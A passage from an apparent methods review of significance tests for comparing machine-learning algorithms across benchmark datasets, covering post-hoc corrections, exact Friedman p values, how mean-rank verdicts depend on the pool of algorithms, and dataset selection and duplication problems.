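| Naive Bayes and CN2 | 0.025 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.038 |
| Nearest neighbour and CN2 | 0.744 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C4.5 and naive Bayes | 0.807 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the 5% level, the Nemenyi test rejects four hypotheses, Holm's procedure five, Shaffer's six and Bergmann–Hommel's eight.

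The comparison of naive Bayes with CN2 shows where the extra power comes from. Shaffer's procedure multiplies the p value for this comparison by 3, because three hypotheses could still be true after seven rejections. But if naive Bayes equals CN2 and exactly two other hypotheses are true, both algorithms must equal some third one. If that is C4.5, then C4.5 equals CN2, a hypothesis with a p value of 0.013. Multiplied by 3, this gives 0.038, which is low enough to reject this set. The evidence against the other exhaustive sets that include the hypothesis that naive Bayes equals CN2 is even stronger.

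García and Herrera concluded that C4.5 and naive Bayes were the best, nearest neighbour and CN2 came in the middle, and the kernel classifier was the worst. Some of the scores behind this ranking look wrong. Nearest neighbour is given an accuracy of 9.8% on OptDigits, a set of handwritten digits, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, and 48.2% on Mushrooms, which has two classes. The paper prints a rank of 1 beside the OptDigits score, but the mean rank is correct only if nearest neighbour came last there. If nearest neighbour had come first on both datasets, the p value for its comparison with C4.5 would be about 0.045 instead of 0.005, and none of the four procedures would find a significant difference between them. The case study therefore illustrates the procedures well but is weak evidence about how the algorithms compare.

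To measure power, García and Herrera repeatedly drew ten datasets from a collection of fifty, using Demšar's method of biasing the draw. Bergmann–Hommel's procedure rejected hypotheses most often, followed by Shaffer's, Holm's and the Nemenyi test. Each procedure rejects every hypothesis that the next one rejects, which guarantees this order, so the experiment could only show how large the gains were. The gain from Bergmann–Hommel's was noticeable even when the draw was unbiased.

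García and Herrera advised against the Nemenyi test. They considered Holm's procedure adequate when there are many datasets relative to the number of algorithms, but strongly encouraged the simpler version of Shaffer's procedure. They recommended the Bergmann–Hommel procedure when the differences are small enough to need it. Their advice is sound, since Shaffer's simpler version is hardly more difficult than Holm's procedure and adds only a short table of divisors.

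### Fixing the question in advance

None of these procedures helps with Demšar's four versions of C4.5. The table gives the results for all six pairs, using his mean ranks and standard error.

| Pair | Gap in mean rank | p | Holm, adjusted | Shaffer, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain and both tuned | 1.179 | 0.016 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Plain and m tuned | 1.143 | 0.019 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
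| cf tuned and both tuned | 0.929 | 0.057 | 0.228 | 0.171 |
| cf tuned and m tuned | 0.893 | 0.067 | 0.228 | 0.202 |
| Plain and cf tuned | 0.250 | 0.607 | 1 | 1 |
| m tuned and both tuned | 0.036 | 0.942 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest p value, 0.016, is above the first threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so Holm's and Shaffer's procedures stop without rejecting any hypotheses. The Bergmann–Hommel procedure also retains all six, because they could all be true together. All three procedures can reject more hypotheses than the Nemenyi test only if the smallest p value is below this same threshold.

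Yet Holm's procedure rejected two hypotheses on the same scores when Demšar compared only plain C4.5 with the other three classifiers. Demšar describes the question about tuning as one "made before collecting the data", and the 5% guarantee depends on this. A researcher who tests all six pairs, finds no significant differences, and then chooses plain C4.5 as the control will report two significant differences without that guarantee.

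Trying Shaffer's procedure first and then switching to Bergmann–Hommel's does not inflate the family-wise error rate. Bergmann–Hommel's procedure rejects every hypothesis that Shaffer's does and keeps that rate at 5% by itself, so the researcher could have used it from the start.

Shaffer calls the choice of which hypotheses to correct for together the "first and perhaps most crucial decision". Her example is a national report on school achievement in 40 American jurisdictions, mostly states. The report compared all 780 pairs, each at a level of 0.05/780. A state official who only wants to compare that state with the other 39 jurisdictions could reasonably use 0.05/39 and find differences that the national report did not.

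García and Herrera warn against repeating the comparison with each algorithm in turn as the control. With k algorithms and a Bonferroni correction for the k − 1 comparisons in each round, this procedure tests each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs at a level of 0.05/(k − 1). If all the algorithms are equal, the expected number of false positives is 0.05k/2, which is 0.1 for four algorithms and 1 for a comparison as large as Shaffer's, with 40 jurisdictions.

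### Exact p values

All these procedures need accurate p values for the individual pairs, but the usual ones come from a normal approximation. In *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017) derived a formula for the exact values using rank sums, which are mean ranks multiplied by the number of datasets.

If k algorithms are equivalent, any two of them are equally likely to get each of the k(k − 1) possible ordered pairs of ranks on a dataset. The formula counts the ways these pairs can produce, over n independent datasets, a difference in rank sums at least as large as the one observed. This takes a computer about half a second for 100 algorithms on 100 datasets.

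The normal curve has the right variance, nk(k + 1)/6, but its tails are too thick. Suppose one of four algorithms comes first and another comes last on all five datasets. The exact p value for that pair is 2/12⁵, or 0.000008, while the normal approximation gives 0.00024, about 30 times as large.

The normal approximation's error hardly matters for a single test at the 5% level. In nearly all the cases that Eisinga and colleagues checked, the normal and exact critical differences in rank sum were identical. The error matters more after correcting for many pairs, because the correction makes the threshold much stricter and the approximation is worst for very small p values. With 25 algorithms and five datasets, the exact critical difference after a Bonferroni correction is 83 (16.6 in mean ranks), but the normal approximation gives 88 (17.6).

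Their main example compares 11 methods of analysing data from a laboratory technique that measures amounts of DNA, using four performance measures in place of datasets.

| Difference in rank sum | Pairs | Normal p, adjusted | Exact p, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 31 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.076 | 0.033 |

The exact calculation finds four significant pairs, while the normal approximation finds only one. However, the four measures come from the same set of genes, and Eisinga and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting rankings are strongly related. The p values are exact only if the rankings are independent, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the calculation than as evidence about the 11 methods.

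Eisinga and colleagues also conclude that the Studentized range, the source of Demšar's critical values for the Nemenyi test, is too lenient when datasets outnumber algorithms, but their comparison doesn't show this. With ten algorithms and 25 datasets, the Studentized range gives a critical difference of 68, and their exact method gives 70. Their method applies a Bonferroni correction to exact p values for single pairs, and that correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap. The Studentized range allows for the overlap, so it should give a somewhat smaller critical difference.

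The exact and normal calculations both assume that all k algorithms are equivalent. If some differ, the assumed variance is usually too large, which reduces power. For plain C4.5 and the version with m tuned, the standard error based on their own ranks is 0.38, whereas Demšar used 0.49.

Conover's test estimates the variance from the observed ranks instead. It has more power, but it does not correct for the number of pairs and relies on the overall test to prevent false positives. That protection works only if all the algorithms are equal. If six are equal and a seventh is far worse, the overall test will nearly always reject, and the researcher will then test 15 true hypotheses at the 5% level and can expect 0.75 false positives.

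The exact method can also handle missing results. One study compared 12 methods on ten datasets but left out one dataset because two of the methods had no result on it. Eisinga and colleagues kept it by combining nine rankings of 12 methods with one ranking of ten. For one pair of methods, this reduced the p value from 0.016 to 0.003. That p value rises to 0.038 after correction for 11 comparisons with a control and to 0.23 after correction for all 66 pairs, so the difference is significant only if the researchers had chosen the control beforehand.

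## Why a verdict on two algorithms can depend on the others

García and Herrera's procedures and Eisinga and colleagues' exact p values all use the difference in mean rank between two algorithms. Alessio Benavoli, Giorgio Corani and Francesca Mangili objected to this in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2016). They showed that changing the other algorithms in a comparison can change whether two algorithms differ significantly, even if the scores of those two stay the same.

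The verdict can depend on the other algorithms because, on a single dataset, the gap in rank between A and B is one plus the number of algorithms that score between them. If B beats A, the gap is 1 when no other algorithm scores between them and 4 when three do. The gap partly reflects the size of the win, since a large win will usually have more algorithms in between than a narrow one. But the size of a win, measured in ranks, also depends on which other algorithms the researcher happened to include.

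### Ten wins each

The note's first example has five algorithms and 20 datasets. Here rank 5 is the best and rank 1 the worst, the reverse of Demšar's convention.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, datasets 1–10 | Rank | Accuracy, datasets 11–20 | Rank | Mean rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 1 | 80% | 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 80% | 5 | 50% | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 55% | 2 | 45% | 1 | 1.5 |
| D | 60% | 3 | 85% | 4 | 3.5 |
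| E | 65% | 4 | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |

Algorithm A beats algorithm B by 30 points on each of ten datasets and loses by 30 points on each of ten others. If a researcher compares only these two algorithms, the t test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test all give p = 1, the strongest possible result in favour of equality.

With C, D and E in the pool, the mean ranks of A and B differ by 1.5. The threshold, with a Bonferroni correction for ten pairs, is

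2.807 × √(5 × 6/(6 × 20)) = 1.40

so B is significantly better than A. When B wins, the other three all score between it and A, and the gap is 4 ranks. When A wins, none of them do, and the gap is 1. The average is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

An anonymous reviewer suggested how this could happen in a real paper. A researcher compares a new algorithm and several weaker variants of it with an existing algorithm B. When B wins, the new algorithm comes second, but when the new algorithm wins, B comes last, behind all the variants. With three variants and 20 datasets, the new algorithm is significantly better than B even if each wins ten times, by the same arithmetic as above. With five variants, the new algorithm can lose to B on 11 of the 20 datasets and still be significantly better, because the gap is (9 × 6 − 11 × 1)/20 = 2.15 and the threshold is 2.08. Papers often include such variants for good reasons,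 so this can happen without anyone intending it.

### Stronger rivals that hide a difference

The other algorithms in the pool can also make a real difference harder to detect. In the second example, the scores of A and B on each dataset come from normal distributions with means of 0 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. C, D and E have means of 5, 6 and 7. There are again 20 datasets, and the researcher tests only A against B, with no correction for other pairs. The sign test detects the difference with a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.046 for the test on mean ranks.

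C, D and E nearly always beat both A and B, so A and B are 1 rank apart on every dataset, as they would be without the others. But the formula for the standard error assumes that all five algorithms are equivalent and that A and B could finish up to four ranks apart. For m algorithms, the assumed variance on one dataset is m(m + 1)/6, which rises from 1 with two algorithms to 5 with five, so the threshold grows by a factor of √5. B must win on 15 datasets for the sign test to give a significant result, but on all 20 for the test on mean ranks to do so.

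In a real study, correcting for ten pairs would raise the threshold to 1.40. The gap between A and B can't exceed 1, so the test could never detect a difference between them with 20 datasets. It would need at least 40, even if B won on every one. A sign test with the same correction would need B to win on at least 17 of the 20 datasets, and would detect the difference about two thirds of the time.

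The standard error assumes that all the algorithms are equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues point out that this assumption is untenable in post-hoc tests, because researchers run them only after the Friedman test has rejected it.

Researchers still use these thresholds. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) compares AtomSD, a new method for finding unusual groups in data, with older methods in nine settings. AtomSD had the best mean rank in all nine, but in three of them its lead over the runner-up was between 1.19 and 1.32, less than the critical difference of 1.40. If AtomSD had ranked first and the same rival second on every dataset, their mean ranks would have differed by only 1, and the difference would not have been significant.

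### Seven real classifiers

For the third example, Benavoli and colleagues measured the accuracy of seven classifiers on 54 datasets by ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. Two of the classifiers were naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, which relaxes the assumption that features are independent. When these two were ranked with the decision-tree learner J48 and AODE, another relative of naive Bayes, naive Bayes had a mean rank of 1.917 and hidden naive Bayes 2.676 (with 4 the best). The difference was significant, with z = 3.06 against a threshold of 2.64. When a variant of J48 replaced AODE, the mean ranks were 2.102 and 2.713, z fell to 2.46, and the difference was no longer significant.

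They repeated the test with every possible pool of four, five or six classifiers. For each pair whose result changed, the table shows how many pools gave a significant difference.

| Pair | Pools of four | Pools of five | Pools of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Naive Bayes and locally weighted naive Bayes | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | No change |
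| Random forest and hidden naive Bayes | 1 of 10 | No change | No change |
| Random forest and AODE | 2 of 10 | No change | No change |

The other 17 of the 21 pairs had the same result in every pool of a given size, so the problem mostly affects pairs whose gap in mean rank is near the threshold. The evidence about such a pair can still be strong. For example, the Wilcoxon test on naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes gives p = 0.0002 whichever other classifiers are present, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs.

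### False positives among equal algorithms

Benavoli and colleagues also cite a 1984 paper by Michael Fligner on type I error. Tests on mean ranks keep the family-wise error rate at 5% when all the algorithms are equal, but don't guarantee that rate among the equal algorithms when one differs from the rest. Oude Voshaar (1980), in *(k − 1)-Mean Significance Levels of Nonparametric Multiple Comparisons Procedures*, had already shown that the rate can exceed the nominal level.

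Suppose algorithms A and B are erratic and equally good, and a steadier algorithm C always scores between them. On every dataset, A then ranks either two places above B or two places below, so the difference in their ranks has a standard deviation of 2. The Nemenyi test's formula uses √2, the value for three equivalent algorithms. With many datasets, the test at the 5% level will therefore show a significant difference between A and B about 10% of the time, or about 8% if the researcher first requires a significant Friedman test.

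If C always comes last instead, the test becomes too conservative, and its false positive rate for A and B is about 0.1%. An algorithm that is better or worse than all the rest does less harm than one that often ranks between them. Oude Voshaar found that when one algorithm differs from the others only by a constant shift, the error rate can exceed the nominal level only if the distributions are very skewed. The loss of power in the second example is probably the more common problem.

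### Testing each pair separately

Benavoli and colleagues recommend a Wilcoxon or sign test on each pair, followed by a correction for the number of pairs such as Holm's. Neither test uses the scores of any other algorithm. Some published counts suggest that this also finds more differences. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, compared 16 algorithms on 132 datasets, and his figures imply that corrected Wilcoxon tests found 21 more significant differences among the 120 pairs than the Nemenyi test did. (With so many datasets, skewed differences could account for some of them, as Urbano's simulations showed.)

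Testing each pair separately also has a drawback, because the results can contradict each other. Suppose three algorithms finish in the order A, B, C on 20 datasets, B, C, A on another 20, and C, A, B on another 20. A beats B on 40 of the 60 datasets, B beats C on 40, and C beats A on 40. A sign test gives p = 0.013 for each pair, or 0.04 after a Bonferroni correction for three pairs. All three differences are significant, which places A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each algorithm has a mean rank of exactly 2, so a test based on mean ranks would find no difference.

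Fey and Clarke (2011), in *Consistency of Choice in Nonparametric Multiple Comparisons*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for tests that use only the order of the scores. With three or more algorithms, no such test can meet all of these conditions:

- It treats all datasets alike.
- With enough datasets, it detects a difference when one algorithm wins on all of them or all but one.
- Its verdict on a pair does not depend on the rest of the pool.
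- If it finds A better than B and B better than C, it also finds A better than C.

The proof adapts Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, with datasets as the voters and algorithms as the candidates. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same theory to benchmarks and also concludes that rules for combining ranks across tasks are unstable when the set of models changes. Fey and Clarke's theorem does not cover the Wilcoxon test, because that test uses the sizes of the differences, but it can also produce circles when those sizes vary greatly between datasets.

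Fey and Clarke also showed that whenever the Friedman-based test's verdicts don't depend on the pool of algorithms, the sign test's verdicts aren't circular. The reverse isn't true, so the sign test is better by this standard, although their result doesn't cover power.

Circles appear to be rare in practice. *Better than Average* (2021) studies the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins against the others, and constructs a case in which adding a third system erases the difference between two others. (The paper prints the third system's scores as 3, 2 and 1, which leaves one system ahead. They should be 3, 1 and 2 to complete the circle.) A search of the paper's results for language-processing systems found no such case with more than ten test examples.

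### What still changes after the remedy

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argued in 2023 that the newer critical difference diagrams, whose bars are based on Holm-corrected Wilcoxon tests, still depend on which classifiers are included in the comparison. They supported this with published accuracies of time series classifiers on 108 datasets.

First, the order by mean rank can change. When they replaced ResNet, a weak deep-learning method, with STSF, a weak method that uses features of time intervals, DrCIF moved from behind InceptionTime to ahead of it. DrCIF is a stronger interval method and InceptionTime a stronger deep-learning one, so each gained from the company of a weaker relative. Fey and Clarke give a more extreme case with seven datasets and four algorithms. Three of the algorithms have rank sums of 17, 16 and 15, and the fourth comes last with 22. Without the fourth, the sums become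 13, 14 and 15, so removing the worst algorithm reverses the order of the other three. (None of these differences is close to significant.)

Second, the corrected verdicts can change with the pool. The Wilcoxon p value for the classifiers MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime is 0.0149 in every pool, but Holm's threshold for it depends on the other pairs.

| Other classifiers in the pool | Threshold for this pair | Significant? |
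| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | Yes |
| ROCKET | 0.025 | Yes |
| ROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.0125 | No |
| ROCKET and ResNet | 0.025 | Yes |
| ROCKET, InceptionTime and ResNet | 0.0125 | No |

The third and fourth rows have the same number of pairs. ResNet does so clearly worse than every other classifier that Holm's procedure rejects the hypotheses involving it first, which relaxes the threshold for the remaining pairs.

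In a larger demonstration, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues tested four strong classifiers together with every possible set of four others from a list of 19, which gave 3,876 pools. Across these pools, they found four different sets of significantly different pairs among the original four classifiers, and the most common set occurred in only 48% of the pools.

A more powerful correction can reduce this instability. The Bergmann–Hommel procedure would find MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime significantly different in all five pools in the table. But unlike Holm's procedure, it relies on the rule that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, and this can fail for separate sign or Wilcoxon tests. Suppose B comes first on half of all datasets and last on the other half, while A always beats C. By the standard of the sign test, B is then equal to both A and C, even though A and C differ.

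### A grid in place of the diagram

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues concluded that researchers should drop corrections for multiple tests. They consider the risk of error for each pair more important than the risk across a whole study. Corrections also make real differences harder to detect, and a researcher can exploit this by adding algorithms until a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one. They add that a complete correction would have to count every version of the new algorithm that its developers tried and discarded, which nobody can do in practice.

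Their alternative to the diagram is the Multiple Comparison Matrix, a grid with a cell for each pair of algorithms. Each cell shows the average difference in score, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected Wilcoxon p value. For MultiROCKET against H-InceptionTime, these are 0.0127, 60/12/36 and 0.0149. Colour shows the average difference, and bold type marks p values below 0.05. A researcher with a new algorithm can print only that algorithm's rows. The grid orders algorithms by average score, and each cell uses only its own pair's results, so adding or removing an algorithm never changes the order of the others or the contents of their cells.

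This stability raises the family-wise error rate. The paper uses results from 24 classifiers, which make 276 pairs. If all 24 were equally good, a full grid with p values below 0.05 in bold would be expected to have about 14 false positives. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues answer that readers should treat the p values as descriptions of the results on these datasets, without drawing conclusions about new ones. However, the bold type encourages readers to draw those conclusions.

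The grid also orders classifiers by their average scores, a measure Demšar had rejected. In 2006 Demšar quoted Geoffrey Webb's doubts about comparing error rates across domains, and Webb later helped create the grid. ROCKET is listed above H-InceptionTime because its average accuracy is 0.0008 higher, and a change of about 9 percentage points on one of the 108 datasets would reverse their order.

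The case against mean ranks is stronger than the case against corrections. With mean ranks, the measured difference between two algorithms depends on which others are included, whereas a correction changes only how strong the evidence for a difference has to be. Researchers can choose the set of comparisons beforehand and report both the uncorrected p values and the corrected verdicts. Readers who care about only some of the pairs, like Shaffer's state official, can then apply their own correction.

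### The size of a win

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also object that mean ranks ignore the size of wins and losses. An algorithm with a 90% chance of a trivial loss and a 10% chance of a major gain would have a poor mean rank, even though many people would choose it.

*MARS*, short for magnitude-aware rank statistics, is a 2026 proposal to include the size of the differences while keeping the ranks. On each dataset, it multiplies an algorithm's rank, with 1 for the best, by the weight

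w = (best score − worst score) / (algorithm's score − worst score)

The best algorithm has a weight of 1, and an algorithm's weight grows as its score approaches the worst score. The formula would divide by zero for the worst algorithm, so that algorithm's weight is the next-largest weight plus the largest step between successive weights. The average of the weighted ranks replaces the mean rank, and the critical difference is rescaled to match the spread of the weighted ranks.

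In the first of the paper's six scenarios, algorithm A scores 95% and B scores 50% on 20 datasets, while on another 20, A scores 94% and B scores 95%. A third algorithm, C, scores 30% on all 40. A and B both have a mean rank of 1.5, but A's MARS score is 1.5 and B's is 3.8, which puts A clearly ahead.

But the weights depend on the best and worst scores in the pool, so C largely determines the gap between A and B. The table shows what happens when only C changes.

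| Accuracy of C | MARS score of A | MARS score of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49% | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 0% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| C not included | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Without C, the difference disappears. With only two algorithms, MARS gives every win a score of 1 and every loss a score of 4, whatever the margin, so it only counts wins. The margin affects the scores only when there is a third algorithm to compare against, which makes MARS more sensitive to the pool of algorithms than ordinary ranks are.

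The ordinary Wilcoxon test handles this scenario without MARS. A's 20 wins are all larger than its 20 losses, so p is about 0.006, and the result doesn't depend on C.

All the evidence for MARS comes from six synthetic scenarios that its authors designed to show where ordinary ranks fail. The most realistic compares eight methods on 40 datasets, with random noise in the scores. In that scenario, the ordinary analysis recovered the true order and separated all eight methods, while MARS found no significant difference between the best method (base accuracy 92%) and the fourth (85%). The paper presents this as an advantage, since noise could occasionally make the two swap places. But with the noise it describes, the better method should win on more than 99% of datasets, so MARS missed a large and consistent difference.

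## Whether benchmark datasets can be treated as a sample

The outcome of a comparison depends on which datasets and algorithms a researcher includes. The tests Demšar recommended assume that the datasets are independent observations and that each score is a good measure of an algorithm's performance on a dataset.

### Errors within each dataset

Dietterich objected that tests across datasets ignore the uncertainty of each comparison. Demšar required only that the scores be reliable, which is enough if their errors are independent across datasets and favour neither algorithm, because such errors only reduce the test's power.

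In the earlier example, measurement error raised the standard deviation of the differences from 2 percentage points to 2.5. If A's average advantage over B is 1.5 points, a t test at the 5% level on 20 datasets would detect it about 89% of the time without measurement error and about 72% with it.

An error that favours the same algorithm everywhere is more serious. Suppose A and B are equally good on average, but the researcher tunes A more carefully, which adds 1 point to its score on every dataset. This shifts the mean difference but leaves the spread unchanged, so the error can't be detected from the results. With the same spread as before, the researcher will find A significantly better about 40% of the time with 20 datasets and about 80% of the time with 50. Adding datasets makes this false finding more likely, much as adding splits did for the resampled t test.

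A wrong choice of splits can have the same effect. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets. Some of these contain groups of related records, such as records from the same hospital. If the classifier is meant for new hospitals, random splits are wrong, because they put records from one hospital in both the training set and the test set. On two grouped datasets, Kendall's tau between the rankings from random and correct splits was only 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means identical rankings. A researcher who always uses random splits will make this mistake on every grouped dataset, and it may well favour the same algorithms each time.

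The Wilcoxon test also handles small datasets badly. If two classifiers disagree on a fifth of examples, a difference of 4 points can easily arise by luck with 100 test examples, while a difference of 1 point is unlikely with 10,000. The test gives the larger difference the higher rank, although it is the weaker evidence. (A hierarchical Bayesian model can give less weight to the noisier datasets.)

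### Where the datasets come from

Researchers cannot draw classification problems at random, because no list of all such problems exists, so they use the datasets that are available. Demšar took his forty datasets from the UCI repository, choosing those with discrete classes and avoiding artificial ones. They include both SPECT and SPECTF, which describe the same heart scans in two ways.

Researchers also choose datasets that suit their method, a practice Demšar simulated in his experiments. The choice can greatly change the reported figures. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) recalculated a published method's average accuracy on eight datasets. Leaving out one difficult dataset raised the average by up to 3.66 points, and leaving out the three with the lowest accuracy raised it by up to 8.66. Rival methods would probably also have scored higher without those datasets, so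 the effect on a comparison could be much smaller.

Even a researcher with no favourite algorithm tends to use the same datasets as everyone else. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) found that researchers tend to accept repositories' data and evaluation set-ups without question. If some oddity of a popular dataset favours algorithm A, A will have that advantage in every study that uses the dataset. Ten papers that test A on the same 20 datasets therefore provide much less evidence than one paper that tests it on 200. Developers also keep the ideas that work on the popular datasets, so new algorithms may work better on those datasets than on new ones.

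When datasets come from a repository, it is hard to say what population a p value refers to. If the population is the repository itself, a study that uses all of it has no other datasets to make inferences about. If the population is every problem that practitioners will face, the repository is not a random sample of it. The most defensible population is probably the datasets that would pass the same selection, but few papers describe their selection well enough for readers to identify them.

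The tests can also be interpreted without assuming a population of datasets. The null hypothesis is then that A and B are equally accurate on each dataset in the study, so only random variation in the data determines which one scores higher. A sign test is valid for this hypothesis if that variation is independent between datasets. But rejecting the hypothesis means only that the algorithms differ in accuracy on some of these datasets, which the researcher probably already knew.

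*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the right test depends on the benchmark's composition and on the criteria for preferring one model to another, and that designers should settle these questions when they create a benchmark. Later users would then at least know which population the datasets are meant to represent.

### Counting one dataset several times

Near-duplicates are the clearest violation of independence, and they are common in research on imbalanced data, where one class is much rarer than the others. Researchers in this field often make several two-class problems from one dataset by choosing different classes to be the rare one. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 73 papers on SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class. The papers used 775 datasets from only 491 sources, and 41 of those sources accounted for half of all uses. Versions of one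 source, a dataset on proteins in *E. coli*, appeared in 42 of the papers.

Including several versions of the same dataset can greatly affect a significance test. Suppose A beats B on eight of ten unrelated datasets, and a researcher includes several versions of each, with the same classifier winning on every version of a given dataset. The table gives the p value of a sign test that counts every version separately, and the test's true type I error rate at a nominal 5% level.

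| Versions of each dataset | Wins for A | p | True type I error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 2 | 16 of 20 | 0.012 | 11% |
| 3 | 24 of 30 | 0.0014 | 34% |

The researcher has learned nothing new from the extra versions, but the result has gone from not significant to highly significant.

Real versions of a dataset don't always have the same winner. If each source has m versions, and the differences between A and B on any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean difference is larger than the t test assumes by a factor of about

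1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten sources, five versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3. The 50 datasets then provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, and a t test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 26% of the time.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* recommends reporting the number of sources as well as the number of datasets, and not treating each version of a source as independent evidence. A simple way to follow this advice is to average the differences within each source and run the test on the averages.

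Finding the duplicates is harder. *ScoringBench* (2026) removed near-identical tasks so that its benchmark would not seem larger than it was. The curators of BeyondArena found that people had re-uploaded many datasets under new names without crediting the source. They suspected that upvotes and medals on Kaggle, a data-science website, encouraged users to make copies look original. They could identify such copies only by tracing each dataset to its origin. They kept 142 of the 1,128 datasets they collected, and duplication was one of the main reasons for rejection.

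### 27 methods on 142 datasets

BeyondArena is a good example of what these tests can do with a large, carefully chosen set of datasets. *Beyond IID* compares 11 models, eight of them in three versions (default, tuned, and tuned and ensembled), for a total of 27 methods. The Friedman statistic is 1374.9 with 26 degrees of freedom (p < 10⁻²⁷³). Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction found significant differences in 260 of the 351 pairs, or 74% (the paper prints 74.6%).

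The methods clearly do not all perform equally, but the p value is a poor measure of how consistent their order is, because with so many datasets even moderate agreement makes it tiny. The largest possible value of the Friedman statistic here is 142 × 26 = 3,692. Dividing the observed value, 1374.9, by this maximum gives 0.37, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the same order on every dataset.

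The best method also depends on the kind of dataset. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6 are tabular foundation models, which learn from many other tables beforehand and then predict on a new table without further training. RealMLP is a neural network that trains on each dataset from scratch. The table lists the method with the best mean rank in each part of the benchmark.

| Datasets | Number | Best mean rank | Significant pairs, out of 351 |
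| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suited to random splits | 103 | TabICLv2 | 265 |
| Split by time | 21 | RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 154 |
| Split by group | 18 | RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 18 |
| Up to 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | 163 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | 214 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 196 |
| More than 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 196 |

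Across all 142 datasets, the RealMLP ensemble had the best mean rank, 7.2, compared with 8.9 for TabPFN-2.6 and 9.5 for TabICLv2. This ranking depends on how many datasets of each kind the curators happened to find. A benchmark with more small tables would favour the foundation models, and no significance test could determine which mixture is right.

Some researchers have tried to make the results depend less on the selection. *SELECTOR* (2022), a study of optimisation algorithms, chose test problems that were not too similar to each other and repeated the choice 30 times. For three pairs of algorithms, the comparison gave the same result in 30, 27 and 25 of the 30 selections. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) looks for small sets of datasets that preserve the ranking from a larger collection. These methods make results more replicable and reduce the computation needed, but even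 a good selection will be unrepresentative if the original collection is.

### Which algorithm is most likely to win

The RealMLP ensemble had the best mean rank, but it came first on only 9.9 datasets, compared with 33.3 for TabICLv2. (The counts are fractional because the benchmark averages over splits.) Wins matter more than mean rank to someone who wants the method most likely to be the best on a new dataset. Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, proposes a way to identify this method.

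The researcher calculates each algorithm's share of wins over n datasets and keeps every algorithm whose share is within

D = 2z√(p(1 − p)/n)

of the largest share, p. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The square root is the usual standard error of a proportion. The formula counts it twice because the leader may have won too often by luck, and the truly best algorithm too rarely. If there are enough datasets, the algorithm most likely to win a new one is among those kept at least 95% of the time.

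This version assumes a large sample and a single best algorithm. Painsky also derives a version for any number of datasets. It limits the largest error in any algorithm's share of wins and remains valid if several algorithms tie for best. Painsky calls the method near optimal because its margin is within a constant factor of a theoretical lower bound. At 95% confidence, the large-sample margin can be up to about 2.4 times that bound.

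Painsky applied the method to a 2014 study by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, which covered 179 classifiers and 121 datasets. Many of the classifiers were the same algorithm in different software, so Painsky kept only the 36 written in R. Random forest won on 25.6% of the datasets, AdaBoost on 13.7% and nearest neighbour on 7.7%. These shares correspond to 117 datasets, for which the simple formula gives D = 15.8 points. Any algorithm with a share of at least 9.8% remains a candidate, which leaves random forest and AdaBoost. Painsky's version for any sample size gives the same two.

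Under the Nemenyi test, by contrast, 28 of the 36 algorithms were not significantly worse than the top one. Painsky attributes this to the test's low power, but that is only part of the explanation. The Nemenyi test compares mean ranks and controls false positives across all 630 pairs, while Painsky's method is meant only to identify the most likely winner. An algorithm that came second on every dataset would have an excellent mean rank without winning on any of them.

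In a second benchmark, the only candidate was AutoGluon, a system that trains and combines several models. It won on 35.1% of the datasets, and the runner-up on 9.0%. (The paper reports 57 datasets, but these percentages match the full benchmark of 111. The conclusion is the same either way.) Eight other algorithms were not significantly worse than AutoGluon under the Nemenyi test.

The third benchmark, TabZilla, was too small for the method. Two algorithms each won 26.7% of what appear to be 30 datasets. With 30 datasets the margin is 32 points, which is larger than the leaders' share, so even an algorithm with no wins remains a candidate. Excluding such an algorithm would take 43 datasets if the leading share stayed at 26.7%. The method is of little use for studies with 10 or 20 datasets, unless one algorithm wins most of them.

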